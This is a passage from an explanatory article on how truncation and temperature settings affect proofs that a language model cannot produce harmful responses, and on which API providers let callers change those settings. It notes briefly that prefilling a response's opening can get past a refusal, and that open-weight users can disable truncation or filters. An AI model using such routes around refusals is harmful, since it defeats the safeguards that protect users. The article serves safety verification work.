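| p = 0.95 at T = 1 | smaller p, lower temperatures, greedy decoding, and an added top-k limit | larger p, or a higher temperature in software that applies temperature first |

A tester who wants one proof to cover many users should check the loosest truncation setting that any of them will have. This takes the most computation, because the tree of reachable responses is largest at that setting. For example, a proof at k = 40 would cover llama.cpp's defaults, which apply k = 40 and then remove further tokens.

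Probability bounds don't carry over between settings in this way. On the borderline prompt from earlier, the chance of harm was 40% without truncation, 53% at p = 0.7 and 100% at k = 1, so an upper bound of 45% would hold for the full distribution but fail at both tighter settings. Lower bounds can fail too. In the first example, the chance of harm is at least 4% at k = 3 but zero at p = 0.95. A tester has to calculate a new bound for each setting, as Wadhwa and colleagues did for Qwen3-4B.

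### Who controls the sampler

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose the sampler. A developer might prove that a prompt has no reachable harmful response at k = 20, but a user could then turn truncation off, which would make every response possible again. Wadhwa and colleagues make a similar point about the filters developers place around open models, which an attacker can remove. They verify the untruncated distribution for this reason, but their bounds apply at temperature 1, and a user can raise the temperature or write the opening of the response. For open models, a guarantee that truncation excludes harmful responses protects only people who use the model through an operator who keeps the settings fixed.

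Companies that run models on their own servers can enforce settings, and by late 2026 the two largest American developers had stopped letting callers change several of them. OpenAI's programming guide *Using GPT-6* tells callers to remove temperature and top-p from any request unless they have switched off the model's reasoning. Callers can't switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can't change the sampler for either model. They can still set temperature and top-p for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna by switching reasoning off.

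The sampling settings that callers can change differ between generations of Anthropic's models. In August 2025, callers of Claude Opus 4.1 could set either temperature or top-p but not both, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can return an error if they set temperature, top-p or top-k, or if the caller writes the start of the model's response, a technique that would get past an opening refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, evidently still accepted the sampling settings in November 2026, since Anthropic noted that text generated with non-default values might lack its watermark.

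A fixed sampler helps a company prove something about its own service, because one certificate for a prompt would apply to every caller who sends it. Outsiders can't check that certificate, because BEAVER needs the model's next-token probabilities, and OpenAI's guide also tells callers to remove the option that returns even the top few of them whenever reasoning is on. The guide doesn't state which temperature or truncation OpenAI uses in that mode, so an outside tester can only draw samples.

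Some services accept sampling settings without using them. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, explains that a request to Claude Opus 4.7 can include temperature, top-p and top-k, but that these settings have no effect. An operator who sent p = 0.9 because a proof covered that value would get no error message, and the responses would come from a sampler that the proof might not cover.
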